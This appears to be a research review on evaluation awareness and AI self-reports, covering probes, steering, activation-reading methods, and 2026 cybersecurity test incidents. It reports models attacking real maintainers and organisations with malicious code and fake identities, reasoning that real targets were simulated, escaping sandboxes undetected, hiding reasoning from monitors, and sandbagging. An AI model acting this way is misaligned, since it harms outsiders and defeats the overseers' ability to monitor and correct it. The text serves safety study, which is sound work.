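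The OLMo checkpoints give another reason for caution. The probe could already separate the prompts after pretraining, before OLMo was trained to act as an assistant. It did better after supervised fine-tuning, and the direction then hardly changed in later stages (the cosine similarity was at least 0.998, where 1 means identical). A pretrained model has been trained on many exam questions and conversations, so it could tell them apart without representing anything about its own situation.

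### Why the probe and the statements barely agree

To measure stated awareness, Heidari and colleagues used the same MASK prompts as for the OLMo checkpoints. They had GPT-5.4 grade each reply from 0 (no sign of awareness) to 3 (changing strategy because of it) and told it to choose the lower grade when in doubt. At least 93.9% of each model's replies received a 0.

The researchers then checked whether the model mentioned a test more often on prompts that the probe scored as more test-like. The rank correlation, which is 0 for no relation and 1 or −1 for a perfect one, was between −0.19 and 0.19 for every model and layer.

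The rarity of the statements explains part of this. If a share s of replies mention a test, and the probe ranks all of them above the rest, the rank correlation still reaches only about

√(3s(1 − s)).

The third column of the table shows the result of this formula for each model, treating all grades above 0 as the same. The last column shows the largest rise in average grade when the researchers steered four of the models towards the test side of the probe's direction.

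| Model | Replies with any sign of awareness | Highest possible correlation | Largest rise from steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 5.4% | 0.39 | 1.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 5.3% | 0.39 | Irregular |
| OLMo 3 7B | 3.2% | 0.31 | 0.7 |
| OLMo 3 32B | 6.1% | 0.41 | 0.2 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.3% | 0.20 | Not tested |
| Nemotron 49B | 0.2% | 0.07 | Not tested |

Qwen3-32B had the highest observed correlation, 0.188, about half the maximum possible. That is equivalent to an AUROC of about 0.74 if the relation ran in the expected direction. But the best random direction in the same model reached 0.134, an AUROC of about 0.67, and in four of the six models the probe did worse than the best random direction. The comparison with random directions is better evidence of a mismatch than the low correlation itself.

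All 1,000 prompts also came from one benchmark, so the comparison measures whether the probe can predict which test prompts the model will remark on. That is harder than telling tests from ordinary use.

Steering along the direction can influence what models say. It raised Qwen3-8B's average grade by about 1.5 on the three-point scale, so the model gave some sign of awareness on most prompts. Qwen3-32B responded erratically and often returned nothing. Steering the other way did not reliably lower the grades, which were already close to zero.

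These results don't show what the direction represents. It comes from sentences about evaluators, so adding it might simply bring up evaluation as a topic. A direction can also represent more than its label suggests. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* tried several ways of building one for Kimi K2.5, and a direction based on the contrast between fiction and reality affected evaluation awareness but also tracked harmfulness.

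### How close a model came to saying it

Aranguri measures something between an internal state and a statement, namely how likely the model was to write that it was being tested. At each sentence boundary in a reasoning trace, the method appends "The user might be testing" and reads the probability that the model gives to each token of it. Multiplying them gives the chance that the model would have written the sentence there:

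P(sentence) = P(first token) × P(second token, given the first) × …

For Kimi K2.5, the highest probability in a single run that the model would say it was being tested separated FORTRESS requests from WildChat prompts with an AUROC of 0.79. Counting how often the model actually said so reached only 0.75, even with 100 runs per prompt. The probability measured before the model had written any reasoning gave an AUROC of 0.74.

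Within FORTRESS, whether a run mentioned a test explained 0.4% of the variation in this score, while whether any of 100 runs of the same prompt mentioned one explained 24.9%. The prompt therefore largely determines how likely Kimi is to mention a test, and whether a particular run does so is due to chance.

When a model mentions a test in some runs of a prompt but not in others, the runs without the remark are poor evidence of how it behaves when unaware of a test, since it was about as ready to make the remark in them. So if the model behaves differently in the two groups, the written remark is a more likely cause than a difference in underlying suspicion.

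The measure depends on the sentence the researcher chooses. Its values correlated at 0.59 with those obtained using "This is clearly a test", but at only 0.08 with those obtained using "This is a fictional scenario". It would also miss a model that recognised tests but had no tendency to write about them. Since FORTRESS requests are harmful, some of the difference between FORTRESS and WildChat may reflect suspicion of the user.

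### Type hints that survive the silence

Researchers don't know in advance whether an ordinary model's behaviour depends on recognising a test. They can avoid this problem by studying a model organism, which they have trained to behave that way. In the coding models that Montoya and colleagues trained, the gaps in the use of type hints (7.0 percentage points in Nemotron and 65.3 in Qwen3.5) remained even when the detector no longer found statements of test awareness. Unless the detector missed subtler remarks, such statements can't explain those gaps.

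Probes could still detect the difference. Montoya and colleagues trained them only on test and ordinary prompts that did not involve coding, then applied them to the coding models' output after removing the statements. The AUROC was 0.81 for Nemotron and 0.71 for Qwen3.5. This transfer makes it less likely that the probes merely learned the layout of coding benchmarks, though tests on different subjects can share a style.

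The model with the much larger gap had the less accurate probe. Two models are too few to establish a trend, but a high AUROC evidently doesn't mean that much of the behaviour depends on the context.

A model organism is useful for checking a detection method because the researchers already know which habit they trained into it. In this case, checking the trace for statements about being tested would have missed the habit.

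Model organisms are a weaker guide to ordinary models. Their training may have linked type hints directly to features of the prompt, without the model recognising a test. Targeted training may also make a habit unusually easy to find in the activations, so a probe that works on the model organism could fail to detect awareness that emerged gradually during ordinary training.

*Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* used another model organism to separate a direction for recognising the situation from one for choosing the action. Strengthening the first made the model behave more as it did in tests, without a proportional rise in how often it said it was being tested. The paper treats this as evidence only that unstated awareness is "mechanistically possible". When the researchers combined steering with removal, they also found that such statements reinforced the change in behaviour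 in that model.

### Turning activations into sentences

A probe detects only what its builders chose to look for. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) describes a method that produces a written description of whatever the activations contain. It uses two models that start as copies of the one under study. The first turns the activations at a token into a short text, and the second tries to reconstruct the activations from that text alone.

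Training makes the reconstruction as close as possible, and the researchers report its quality as

variance explained = 1 − (reconstruction error / error from always guessing the average activations).

The finished systems reached 0.6 to 0.8. This objective doesn't require the text to be true or even readable, so the researchers first trained both copies on summaries of ordinary text, and they added a penalty that helps keep the descriptions legible.

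They used the readings when auditing Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. In one run of the blackmail scenario, the model chose not to blackmail the engineer who planned to replace it. Its reasoning never mentioned a test, but the readings included the phrase "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

The researchers measured this across many transcripts by taking readings at 50 random tokens in each one and having another model check the readings for references to a test. They counted a transcript if even one reading was positive. This rule is vulnerable to false alarms. If 1% of readings were wrongly positive, independently of one another, about 40% of transcripts would be counted.

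The actual rate in ordinary use was much lower. Among 50 transcripts from Anthropic's internal use of its coding tool, Claude Code, two counted as aware, and both were conversations about designing evaluations. With a sample of 50, the true rate could be somewhat higher, but the rate of false alarms on single readings must be well below 1% in transcripts of this kind.

However, the definition of awareness is broad. On a coding benchmark, the statement "Consistent with swebench task format" counts as awareness. A model can recognise where a problem comes from without believing that it is being tested, just as a student can when practising on old exam papers.

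### Why nobody can check the readings directly

A substantial share of the easily checked claims in the readings are false. For a text about Korean historical records, one reading included the name of a chronicle that does not appear in the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that general themes were more reliable than details, and that a claim was more likely to be true if it recurred at several nearby tokens.

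They could establish this because they had the text to check it against, but there is nothing comparable for checking a claim that Claude suspects a test. Asking Claude would only produce another statement, and the method exists because statements may be incomplete.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore made three changes that should raise or lower the model's suspicion: they compared evaluations with real use, steered the model's activations, and rewrote scenarios to make them more realistic. The readings moved as predicted each time, even in transcripts with almost no stated awareness. They conclude that the method can identify unstated awareness.

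Two of these results have another explanation. The model that writes the readings started as a copy of Claude, so it may infer from information about the text that the scenario is a test, even if the original model did not. Its readings would then also mention tests more often in evaluations and less often in realistic scenarios. Steering is harder to explain this way because it acts on the activations directly. But it shows that the readings respond to a suspicion someone has added, which is easier to detect than one that arose on its own.

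A separate experiment gives better evidence that readings can capture something the model uses. The researchers asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but included a formula in the system prompt that rewarded even ones. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, although the reward appeared in the readings. The researchers then changed "reward" to "penalty" in the readings, converted both versions back into activations, and steered the model with the difference between them. The model gave odd numbers more often than when they steered it with a random direction.

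In that experiment, the prompt stated the reward, so the researchers knew what a correct reading should contain. They don't know this when a reading indicates suspicion of a test.

Anthropic has since reported internal signs of evaluation awareness for newer models. According to cheema's *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), an investigator with tools for reading activations examined each audit transcript of Claude Mythos 5.2, and a judge model scored the findings from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or higher meant the internal evidence connected awareness of a test to a concrete choice. 43% of transcripts scored that high, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5.

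cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. The objection is a fair one. A judge that connects a reading to a choice hasn't tested what the model would have done otherwise, and awareness need not change behaviour at all, as Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, point out.

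### The position in December 2026

On 2 December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute published *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, based on its tests of frontier models before release. Monitorability is how well monitors can catch a system doing something undesirable. The monitor is usually another model that reviews the system's actions, its reasoning or both. The accompanying technical paper, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), concludes that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, "some faster than we anticipated".

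In one of these tests, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of runs, according to the Chinese news report *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (凤凰网, 2026). The model could consider this without concluding that it was true, so the figure doesn't show how often it treated the situation as a test. Google's Gemini 4 Argon went further and wrote in its reasoning that the evaluator was reading its chain of thought.

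Two other findings suggest that a trace with no mention of a test will become weaker evidence that the model didn't recognise one. Without writing out any working, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for the models tested earlier was about 6 minutes. Recognising a test probably takes far less reasoning than solving such a problem, so a capable model has little need to write that reasoning out.

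Recent models were also better than earlier ones at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, although they struggled to do so over tens of thousands of words. AISI tested this only with explicit instructions and gives no figure for how often it happens in ordinary use. OpenAI found that agents wrote much less reasoning when told that a monitor was watching.

Monitors that see only actions also miss some escapes. In AISI's least protected simulated sandbox, Mythos 5.2 escaped undetected in 45% of the runs in which it tried, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. It refused in 64% of its runs across the whole test. If it refused equally often in that sandbox, it escaped undetected in about 16% of all runs there. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complex actions. The model tested was a pre-release version with its safeguards switched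 off.

AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially for behaviour that is hard to hide or requires long reasoning. It sees no sign that the decline will reverse on its own.

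## Telling a model that the situation is a test, or real

A developer can tell a model whether it is being tested, instead of looking for signs that it has recognised a test. The developer may write in the prompt that a scenario is real, so that the model takes it seriously, or that a target is part of an exercise, so that the model is willing to attack it. This is useful only if models act on such statements. In 2026, several models attacked real organisations during tests, and some wrote that their targets were simulated.

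### Hypothetical and real versions of a harmful task

*The Challenge of Test Awareness in AI Evaluation* describes experiments by Abdelnabi and Ahmed Salem (2025) on four reasoning models. The models received harmful tasks that they could carry out by calling a tool, and each task came in two versions. For example, one version described the task as hypothetical and asked for a fake academic transcript from "Test University", while the other described it as real and named Stanford University. A program checked whether the model called the tool, so the result didn't depend on another model's judgement.

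The researchers also changed the models' test awareness by editing their weights. They collected reasoning traces for pairs of requests, such as a vaccine-misinformation post meant for either a mock website or a realistic-looking health forum. A judge model marked passages about whether the situation was a test and passages only about the task. The researchers averaged the activations over each passage and trained a probe to separate the two kinds. They then steered three of the models by adding the probe's "aware" direction to their weights or subtracting it.

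Without steering, QwQ mentioned a test on 22.9% of the harmful requests in HarmBench. Steering it towards test awareness raised this to 54.7%, and steering it away lowered it to zero. Steering had a less consistent effect on harmful actions. The table shows how often each model carried out the harmful task.

| Model and version of the task | No steering | Towards awareness | Away from awareness |
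|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ, real | 36.2% | 56.3% | 28.8% |
| QwQ, hypothetical | 69.7% | 85.2% | 53.0% |
| Qwen3, real | 20.1% | 22.2% | 41.8% |
| Qwen3, hypothetical | 37.5% | 42.2% | 68.0% |
| Distill-Qwen, real | 12.0% | 27.5% | 9.4% |
| Distill-Qwen, hypothetical | 20.8% | 40.2% | 15.4% |
| o3-mini, real | 20.8% | – | – |
| o3-mini, hypothetical | 37.5% | – | – |

Steering towards test awareness made QwQ and Distill-Qwen more likely to comply with harmful requests, as if the task were an exercise without consequences. Qwen3 complied more when steered away from awareness, which suggests that its good behaviour had depended partly on test awareness. But steering Qwen3 towards awareness also raised its compliance slightly, so editing the weights may also have weakened its refusals in general. Edits of the same size in random directions would show how much of the change came from this weakening.

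The result for QwQ seems to conflict with the experiment by Fan and colleagues, in which a sentence about a safety test made QwQ-32B much more likely to refuse. The probe's training passages may explain the difference, because they could mix remarks about safety tests with remarks about ability tests or the absence of real consequences.

The wording of the task had a more consistent effect. Without steering, all four models complied 1.7 to 1.9 times as often with the hypothetical version. Most of that gap remained after steering away from test awareness, so it probably doesn't depend only on the state that the probe detects. A simpler explanation is that a fake transcript from a university that doesn't exist harms nobody, so a model could reasonably treat that request more leniently without suspecting a test.

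The two versions of the example also use different university names as well as different labels, and there is no version without a label. The comparison therefore can't show whether "hypothetical" raised compliance or "real" lowered it.

Jonnalagadda's May 2026 draft, based on 32,170 trials, comes closer to isolating the effect of the label. Labels already present in benchmark prompts predicted shifts in how often models refused, but prompts with such labels may differ from other prompts in many ways. The draft also tested inserting clauses into otherwise unchanged prompts, and no single clause had a robust effect. A bare label may therefore have less effect than the details that usually come with it, such as a fictional institution.

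### The July 2026 incident

These experiments used short requests. An agent in a long cybersecurity test can gather its own evidence about whether its surroundings are real, and it may already have a plan by then.

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute tested several models by asking them to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a simulated network. The testers deliberately allowed internet access and switched off some safety filters. According to the institute's *Incident Report*, agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Identities* (2026) gives the institute's count of 19 such actions, 17 by Claude Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

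Nine of the ten runs were by Mythos 5, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Those nine were 21% of its 43 runs, compared with one of the other 79 runs, or about 1%.

In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and used fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The code was not accepted, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported that AISI's researchers did not yet know when the agent understood that it was acting in the real world.

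Mythos 5 had referred to the people it targeted as "personas". If it attacked them because it mistook them for characters in the exercise, correcting the mistake should have stopped it. UK AISI tested this in a follow-up, announced in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026). *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) gives the full results.

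### Replaying the attack with corrected notes

When a run produces more text than a model can take in at once, the system replaces the transcript with a summary, and the model continues from there. This step is called compaction. Järviniemi and colleagues compacted the transcript when Mythos 5 was about to submit the malicious code, and then edited the summary.

In every version, they replaced misleading terms such as "personas" with neutral ones such as "people". They then added an even number of clarifications, from 0 to 16, in random combinations. These indicated, for example, that the maintainer was a real outsider, that the model was on the live internet, that the maintainer was not an authorised target, or that the attack wouldn't help the model complete the challenge.

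The researchers ran 25 continuations of up to 50 turns at each of the nine levels, or 225 for each model. A simulator without internet access produced the tool results, so no action reached a real person. Separately, they gave the model the same summaries and asked it direct questions about the maintainer instead of letting it continue the task.

With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But the attack rate stayed the same as the number of clarifications rose, and with all 16 the model continued the attack in 25 of 25 runs.

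The researchers then told the model, in a new section of the summary, not to attack the maintainer and to undo what it had already done. The model still attacked in 3 of 25 runs, which is worrying, and with so few runs the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 31%. But it attacked far less often than before, so text in the summary could change its behaviour.

### What the gap between answers and actions means

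Mythos 5 gave its answers in separate conversations, so when it continued the task, its context didn't contain the sentence "this would harm a real person" unless it wrote something similar itself. The replay therefore shows that being able to give the right answer didn't restrain the model, but not what the model would have done if it had written that answer before continuing.

Depending on the model, between 11% and 57% of attacking runs contained explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems. In the other attacking runs, the model had written no judgement about harm that it could ignore.

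The wording of the question also affects the size of the gap. When the question was whether the attack would harm real people, six of the seven models in the main comparison frequently attacked despite answering yes. When the question was whether the maintainer was real, only Mythos 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Opus 5 showed a clear gap. A question about harm may lead a model to consider harm for the first time, so its answer may not reflect what it was thinking during the attack.

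The model's behavior may also have changed in smaller ways that the flat attack rate doesn't show. Järviniemi and colleagues counted a run as an attack if the model completed a harmful action, attempted one or prepared for one. A model that became more hesitant but still made some preparations would therefore count the same as one that carried out the action without hesitating.

The edited summary also still listed the attack among the next steps, so Mythos 5 was reading both that the maintainer was real and that it should continue. It may have given more weight to the plan. Someone who interrupts an agent with a correction usually doesn't leave the opposite instruction in place.

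None of this explains why Mythos 5 reasoned so badly about the maintainer. When asked whether the maintainer was real, it often gave reasons that weren't evidence either way. In 90% of its answers, for example, it cited a file that showed only that the maintainer used an AI coding assistant. The researchers identified 15 kinds of invalid argument, all in favor of the maintainer being simulated.

Mythos 5 also became more likely to give that answer as the attack went on, even with all 16 clarifications in the summary. New evidence doesn't seem to explain the change. In 18 of the 25 runs, another model judged that the tool results pointed away from a link between the maintainer and the exercise. It judged that they pointed towards a link in only one run. Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training to complete tasks encourages it, but they lack the information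 about training needed to confirm this.

### When the prompt wrongly rules out the internet

Two days after AISI discovered its incident, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations during tests. Anthropic later found a fourth case. Ciaran Martin, who founded the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, pointed out to Scientific American that AISI had enabled internet access on purpose, while Anthropic's tests had it by accident.

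The prompts in Anthropic's tests falsely stated that the models had no internet access and didn't specify which systems they were allowed to attack. At first Anthropic thought that Claude had attacked real targets because it believed they were part of the simulation. Anthropic concluded in *An Alignment Assessment of Recent Cybersecurity Incidents* (September 2026) that it had relied too heavily on what Claude said it believed.

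The new assessment found the most serious problems in Mythos 5, which uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public repository for Python software. Fifteen outside machines installed it, probably all belonging to security companies that scan new packages. The model later got into one company's database.

Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the results of the model's tool calls, one at a time and without the rest of the transcript. The copies judged that 79% of the results probably came from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly labelled only 1% of the results as signs of the real internet. It had treated 72% as part of the simulation and had not addressed whether the other 27% were real.

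Mythos 5 could therefore recognise the evidence but misread it in context. The false statement in the prompt may be one reason. But the separate copies also lacked the rest of the transcript, including the model's plan and earlier decisions, so this comparison can't show how much the statement contributed.

Anthropic then restarted the run at two early points and added evidence that the internet was real or fake. In restarts from just before the model committed to the upload, evidence that the internet was real raised the share of runs in which the model said, or at least considered, that it was real from about 11% to 88%. The share in which the model took actions outside the test environment stayed at about 45%. As in AISI's replay, the model's statements about whether the situation was real changed much more than its actions.

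However, when the researchers added a more direct line saying that the host was live on the public internet and not an emulation, the model never uploaded the package by its original route. In 22% of runs, it looked for a simulated place to upload the package instead. This suggests that the model was still trying to do the task but avoided a target it could no longer treat as simulated.

### Statements written into the reasoning

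Another of the incidents gives the clearest comparison of "real" and "simulated". An internal research model, about as capable as Mythos 5, lost contact with its assigned target machine when the test environment shut that machine down. The model spent about 50,000 tokens reasoning about whether the internet it could reach was real, concluded that this internet was a replica, and attacked outsiders' systems. It stopped when it recognised the name of a real company.

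That outcome was lucky, because when Anthropic restarted the run from the same point, the model backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of runs. Anthropic then began the model's reasoning with one of three kinds of statement. The model backed off in every run with a statement that the situation was real, in 14% of runs with a neutral statement, and in no runs with a statement that the situation was a simulation.

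Compared with the matched neutral version, "real" raised the rate by 86 percentage points and "simulated" lowered it by 14, to zero, so a larger drop was not possible. The statements appeared in the model's own reasoning, where it may treat them as conclusions it has already reached, so the same statement from a user may have less effect.

A model that knows its target is real may still need information about whether it is allowed to attack. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise allowed the attack, partly because the company had the same name as the fictional target. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead significantly less often.

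### Does "simulation" work where "real" fails?

The two sets of incidents seem to suggest that models act on statements that a situation is simulated but ignore statements that it is real. Anthropic's models read that they had no internet access and then treated real systems as simulated. In AISI's replay, Mythos 5 read that the maintainer was real and attacked anyway.

The first half of that conclusion isn't supported by a suitable comparison. Anthropic found the incidents by searching a very large number of transcripts for runs that had gone wrong, so we can't tell from them how often models attack after reading such a statement. To measure the statement's effect, researchers would have to run the same challenge with the false statement, with a true one and with none.

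In AISI's incident, Mythos 5 came to describe real people as simulated even though the prompt, which presented the task as a competition, didn't say that the internet was unavailable. So the false statement isn't necessary for this mistake. We can't tell whether it makes the mistake more common by comparing this case with Anthropic's, because the tasks were different.

The second half is wrong as a general rule, because telling the model "this is real" worked in two of Anthropic's experiments. The table lists these experiments alongside the cases where corrections had little or no effect.

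| Model | Added text | Where it appeared | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5, PyPI incident | Evidence that the system was real | A tool result | No significant change in actions |
| Mythos 5, PyPI incident | A plain statement that the host was live | A tool result | No uploads by the original route |
| Mythos 5, PyPI incident | A reminder to stay within scope | The latest message | Stopped in 90% of runs |
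| Mythos 5, PyPI incident | The same reminder | Three turns earlier | Stopped in 40% |
| Research model | "Real", neutral or "simulated" | Its own reasoning | Backed off in 100%, 14% and 0% |
| Mythos 5, AISI replay | 16 clarifications | Its summary | Attacked in 25 of 25 runs |
| Mythos 5, AISI replay | The same, plus an order not to attack | Its summary | Attacked in 3 of 25 runs |

The reminder to stay within scope gives the best clue to why some statements failed. The same wording had less than half the effect after three turns of the model's own work. Without any reminder, the model never stopped. In AISI's replay, the clarifications had to keep the model from continuing a plan it had already begun, for up to 50 turns, so their effect may have worn off or never been strong enough.

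Time alone can't explain this, since the model mostly obeyed the order not to attack over the same number of turns. The order may have worked better because the model didn't have to infer what to do, as it did from a fact about the maintainer. But the order also had its own section at the end of the summary, while the other clarifications were scattered through it, so the replay can't separate the effect of the order's wording from that of its position.

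The two tests also measured different outcomes. Anthropic measured whether the model used one particular route over a few turns, while AISI counted any attack or preparation over a much longer period. If AISI had used Anthropic's plain statement, Mythos 5 might have avoided the attack at first and then found another reason to resume it, much as it looked for a simulated route in Anthropic's test.

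### Anthropic's reply and newer models

Anthropic published its reply alongside AISI's findings on 23 October. According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic called Mythos 5's use of fake identities "a severe form of dishonesty". It also said that AISI had deliberately enabled internet access, which is no longer AISI's standard practice, and that the test ran without the safeguards on Anthropic's generally released models. Those conditions help explain how the model could reach real people, but they don't explain why it attacked them.

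Newer Claude models did better in both organisations' tests. In Anthropic's simulated version of the PyPI incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Järviniemi and colleagues tested eight models on 100 simulated cybersecurity challenges with stated limits. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside those limits.

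| Model | Runs | Attempted delivery |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 500 | 1% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% |

Opus 5, Mythos 5.1 and GPT-5.5 almost never got this far, but all three frequently continued the attack in the replay of the July incident. Some of the difference is due to the replay's broader definition of attack. The replay also started with the attack already under way. If models tend to continue what they have begun, a test that starts from the beginning will miss much of the risk that a model will carry on with a bad plan it takes over.

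XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes a disagreement between Anthropic and AISI about why the newer models improved. In its September assessment, Anthropic credits changes in training and reports that adding alignment exercises to training reduced biased reasoning on a separate test. AISI says it can't confidently attribute the improvement to better alignment, because the newer Claude models also suspected much more often that someone was testing their alignment. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2% of its runs.

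The evidence doesn't settle which explanation is right, and both could be partly right. Anthropic's own result also calls for caution, because Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions in its simulation only after writing, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated.

A model that suspects its targets are simulated may attack more than it would in real use, while one that suspects its alignment is being tested may attack less. Telling a model "this is a test" could encourage either suspicion, which may explain why awareness of being tested had such different effects on the models in Abdelnabi and Salem's study.

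GPT-6 Astra is the hardest case to interpret. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) found that the model carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models. In 89% of runs, it correctly wrote that its tool results were fabricated. It may therefore have known that the attacks would harm nobody, but they still broke the limits stated in the task.

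Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators not to dismiss bad behaviour just because a model says it is in a simulation. Models have said so while attacking real people, and OpenAI found such suspicions in 0.76% of its internal traffic from actual use.

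## Self-reports and warnings as safeguards: the arguments for and against

Mythos 5 described real people as simulated while it was attacking them, so a developer can't take a model's account of itself at face value. But an imperfect statement can still be useful if it exposes problems that people would otherwise miss. The argument that disclosure makes models safer has four premises:

1. The model has the relevant information.
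2. It states that information accurately.
3. A person or a program reads the statement.
4. The outcome depends on that reading.

All four conditions must hold in the same case. If each holds in 90% of the cases where the earlier ones do, disclosure affects the outcome in only about 66% of cases (0.9⁴).

The argument for the information premise is that a model has better access to its own work than any outside reader does. In *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (2026), OpenAI's Barak, Wu and colleagues point out that a model reporting on its answer can draw on the activations that produced it, including reasoning it never wrote down. They haven't yet measured how much this improves the report. Access also doesn't help with a mistake the model hasn't detected. Theron's small models, for example, were almost certain of their solutions at the first wrong step.

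Training can make a model's statements about itself more accurate, for example by rewarding well-calibrated confidence, but ordinary training seems to work against this. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) summarises one study in which models hedged little because they favoured helpfulness and decisiveness, and another in which models' stated confidence averaged 94% regardless of the quality of their explanations. A model can also leave something out entirely, such as its awareness that it is being tested.

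A program can read every statement a model makes, but people check less thoroughly. *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,000 US users of AI and found that asking the chatbot how confident it was ranked among their least common ways of checking an answer. They more often searched online or looked at the sources it gave.

An outside rule such as MIRROR's router is the easiest way to ensure that the last premise holds, though it also stops the model from doing some work it would have done correctly. Without a rule, the outcome depends on what the reader decides to do.

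### Training a model to confess

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an attempt to make the second premise true through training. After the model answers, it receives a system message requesting a "confession". In this report, it lists the instructions its answer should have followed, including implicit ones, and assesses whether it followed each. It also lists any uncertainties and difficult judgement calls.

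Training rewards the answer for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. A separate reward model scores the confession only for honesty, and this score never affects the answer's reward. A model that cheats and admits it therefore keeps any reward from cheating and gets a further reward for the admission.

The reward model doesn't need to know in advance whether the answer broke a rule. OpenAI expects honesty to win because a true account with evidence is usually easier to produce than a convincing false one. Barak and colleagues explain the incentive with an example that can be put as a simple condition. Let v be the chance that the judge accepts an honest admission, and t the chance that it accepts a false denial. Honesty earns more on average when

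v > t.

Honesty can be the model's better strategy even when the judge is easy to fool. If the judge accepts half of all false denials, it only needs to accept more than half of honest admissions. A model that has rigged a programming test can show exactly how it did so, which makes its admission easy to verify.

One experiment tested this with a deliberately weak judge that was bad at counting. The model had to write text in which each sentence had a set number of words. In a letter from a chef, the sentences were supposed to alternate between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence, although the real counts didn't match. In its confession, it admitted that it hadn't met the requirement.

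During training, the weak judge's scores for the answers rose while the answers' true accuracy fell. The same judge scored the confessions, but these became more accurate and eventually disclosed nearly all the model's failures. The test favors the method, because even a judge that counts badly can check a single miscount once a confession identifies it.

### How much misbehaviour the confessions missed

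OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking in this way and tested it on tasks designed to provoke misbehaviour, such as cheating, breaking instructions and making things up. On average, the probability that the model failed to comply and then didn't confess was 4.4%.

That figure appears to be a share of all cases, including those in which the model behaved well. The share of misbehaviour that went unconfessed would then be

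missed misbehaviour = 4.4% / rate of misbehaviour.

The 4.4% is a share of all cases, so the chance that the model fails to confess a particular act of misconduct depends on how often it misbehaved. That chance is 8.8% if it misbehaved in half of the cases and 22% if it misbehaved in a fifth of them.

According to OpenAI, nearly all the misses happened because the instructions were ambiguous or the model hadn't detected its mistake. The model lacked the relevant information in these cases, so a stronger reward for honesty would not have helped much.

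In their January 2026 follow-up, Barak and colleagues compared confessions before and after a newer round of training. When the model had behaved badly, training made it more likely to admit that it had failed an objective and less likely to say it was unsure whether the behaviour had occurred. Training made little difference when the model had behaved well, because it rarely accused itself wrongly even beforehand.

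The results got worse on one test, which concerned sandbagging (deliberately doing badly). The model learned that its developers would not deploy it if it scored above 50%. After training, its confessions more often fell short of full admissions. In most of these cases, the model admitted to submitting wrong answers but didn't explicitly say that it had done so to stay under the limit.

Barak and colleagues call these cases borderline, but the missing motive matters because a developer would respond very differently to a model that doesn't know the answers than to one that is hiding what it knows. To tell which it is, the developer could ask the same questions without the threat and see whether the score rises. This test doesn't depend on the model's account of its motives.

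### When honesty stops paying

Confession training could fail when the condition v > t does not hold. Suppose a model has tampered with a measurement so subtly that the judge would accept a clean report 98% of the time. An honest explanation would be complicated, and the judge would misunderstand and reject it 10% of the time. Then v is 0.90 and t is 0.98, so training rewards concealing the tampering. The model could still look candid by confessing to a few trivial faults.

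A developer could make it riskier for a model to stay silent about flaws by planting some that the judge already knows about. This would work only if the model also learned to be honest about unplanted flaws. A model that can recognise a test might learn to be honest only about flaws that look planted.

Barak and colleagues raise a different limitation. A model may honestly answer the questions in the confession form but leave out problems nobody thought to ask about. A reasoning trace can reveal such problems because it has no fixed form. In their tests, a monitor given the confession, either with the trace or instead of it, did worse in many cases than a monitor given only the trace, and better in some. Some of the tests were poorly suited to confessions because they measured how factors such as a hint or bias influenced the answer, not whether the model had done something wrong.

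### Why a confession can't undo the act

The model writes its confession after its answer, so the confession can't change the answer. OpenAI says of confessions, "They do not prevent bad behavior; they surface it." Rewarding the confession separately also gives the model no reason to behave better, and in the word-count experiment its behavior got worse while its confessions improved.

Someone could still prevent harm by reading the confession before releasing the answer, for example when a draft report cites an invented source. This would not have worked for the malicious package that Mythos 5 uploaded to PyPI, because outside machines could install it as soon as it was online.

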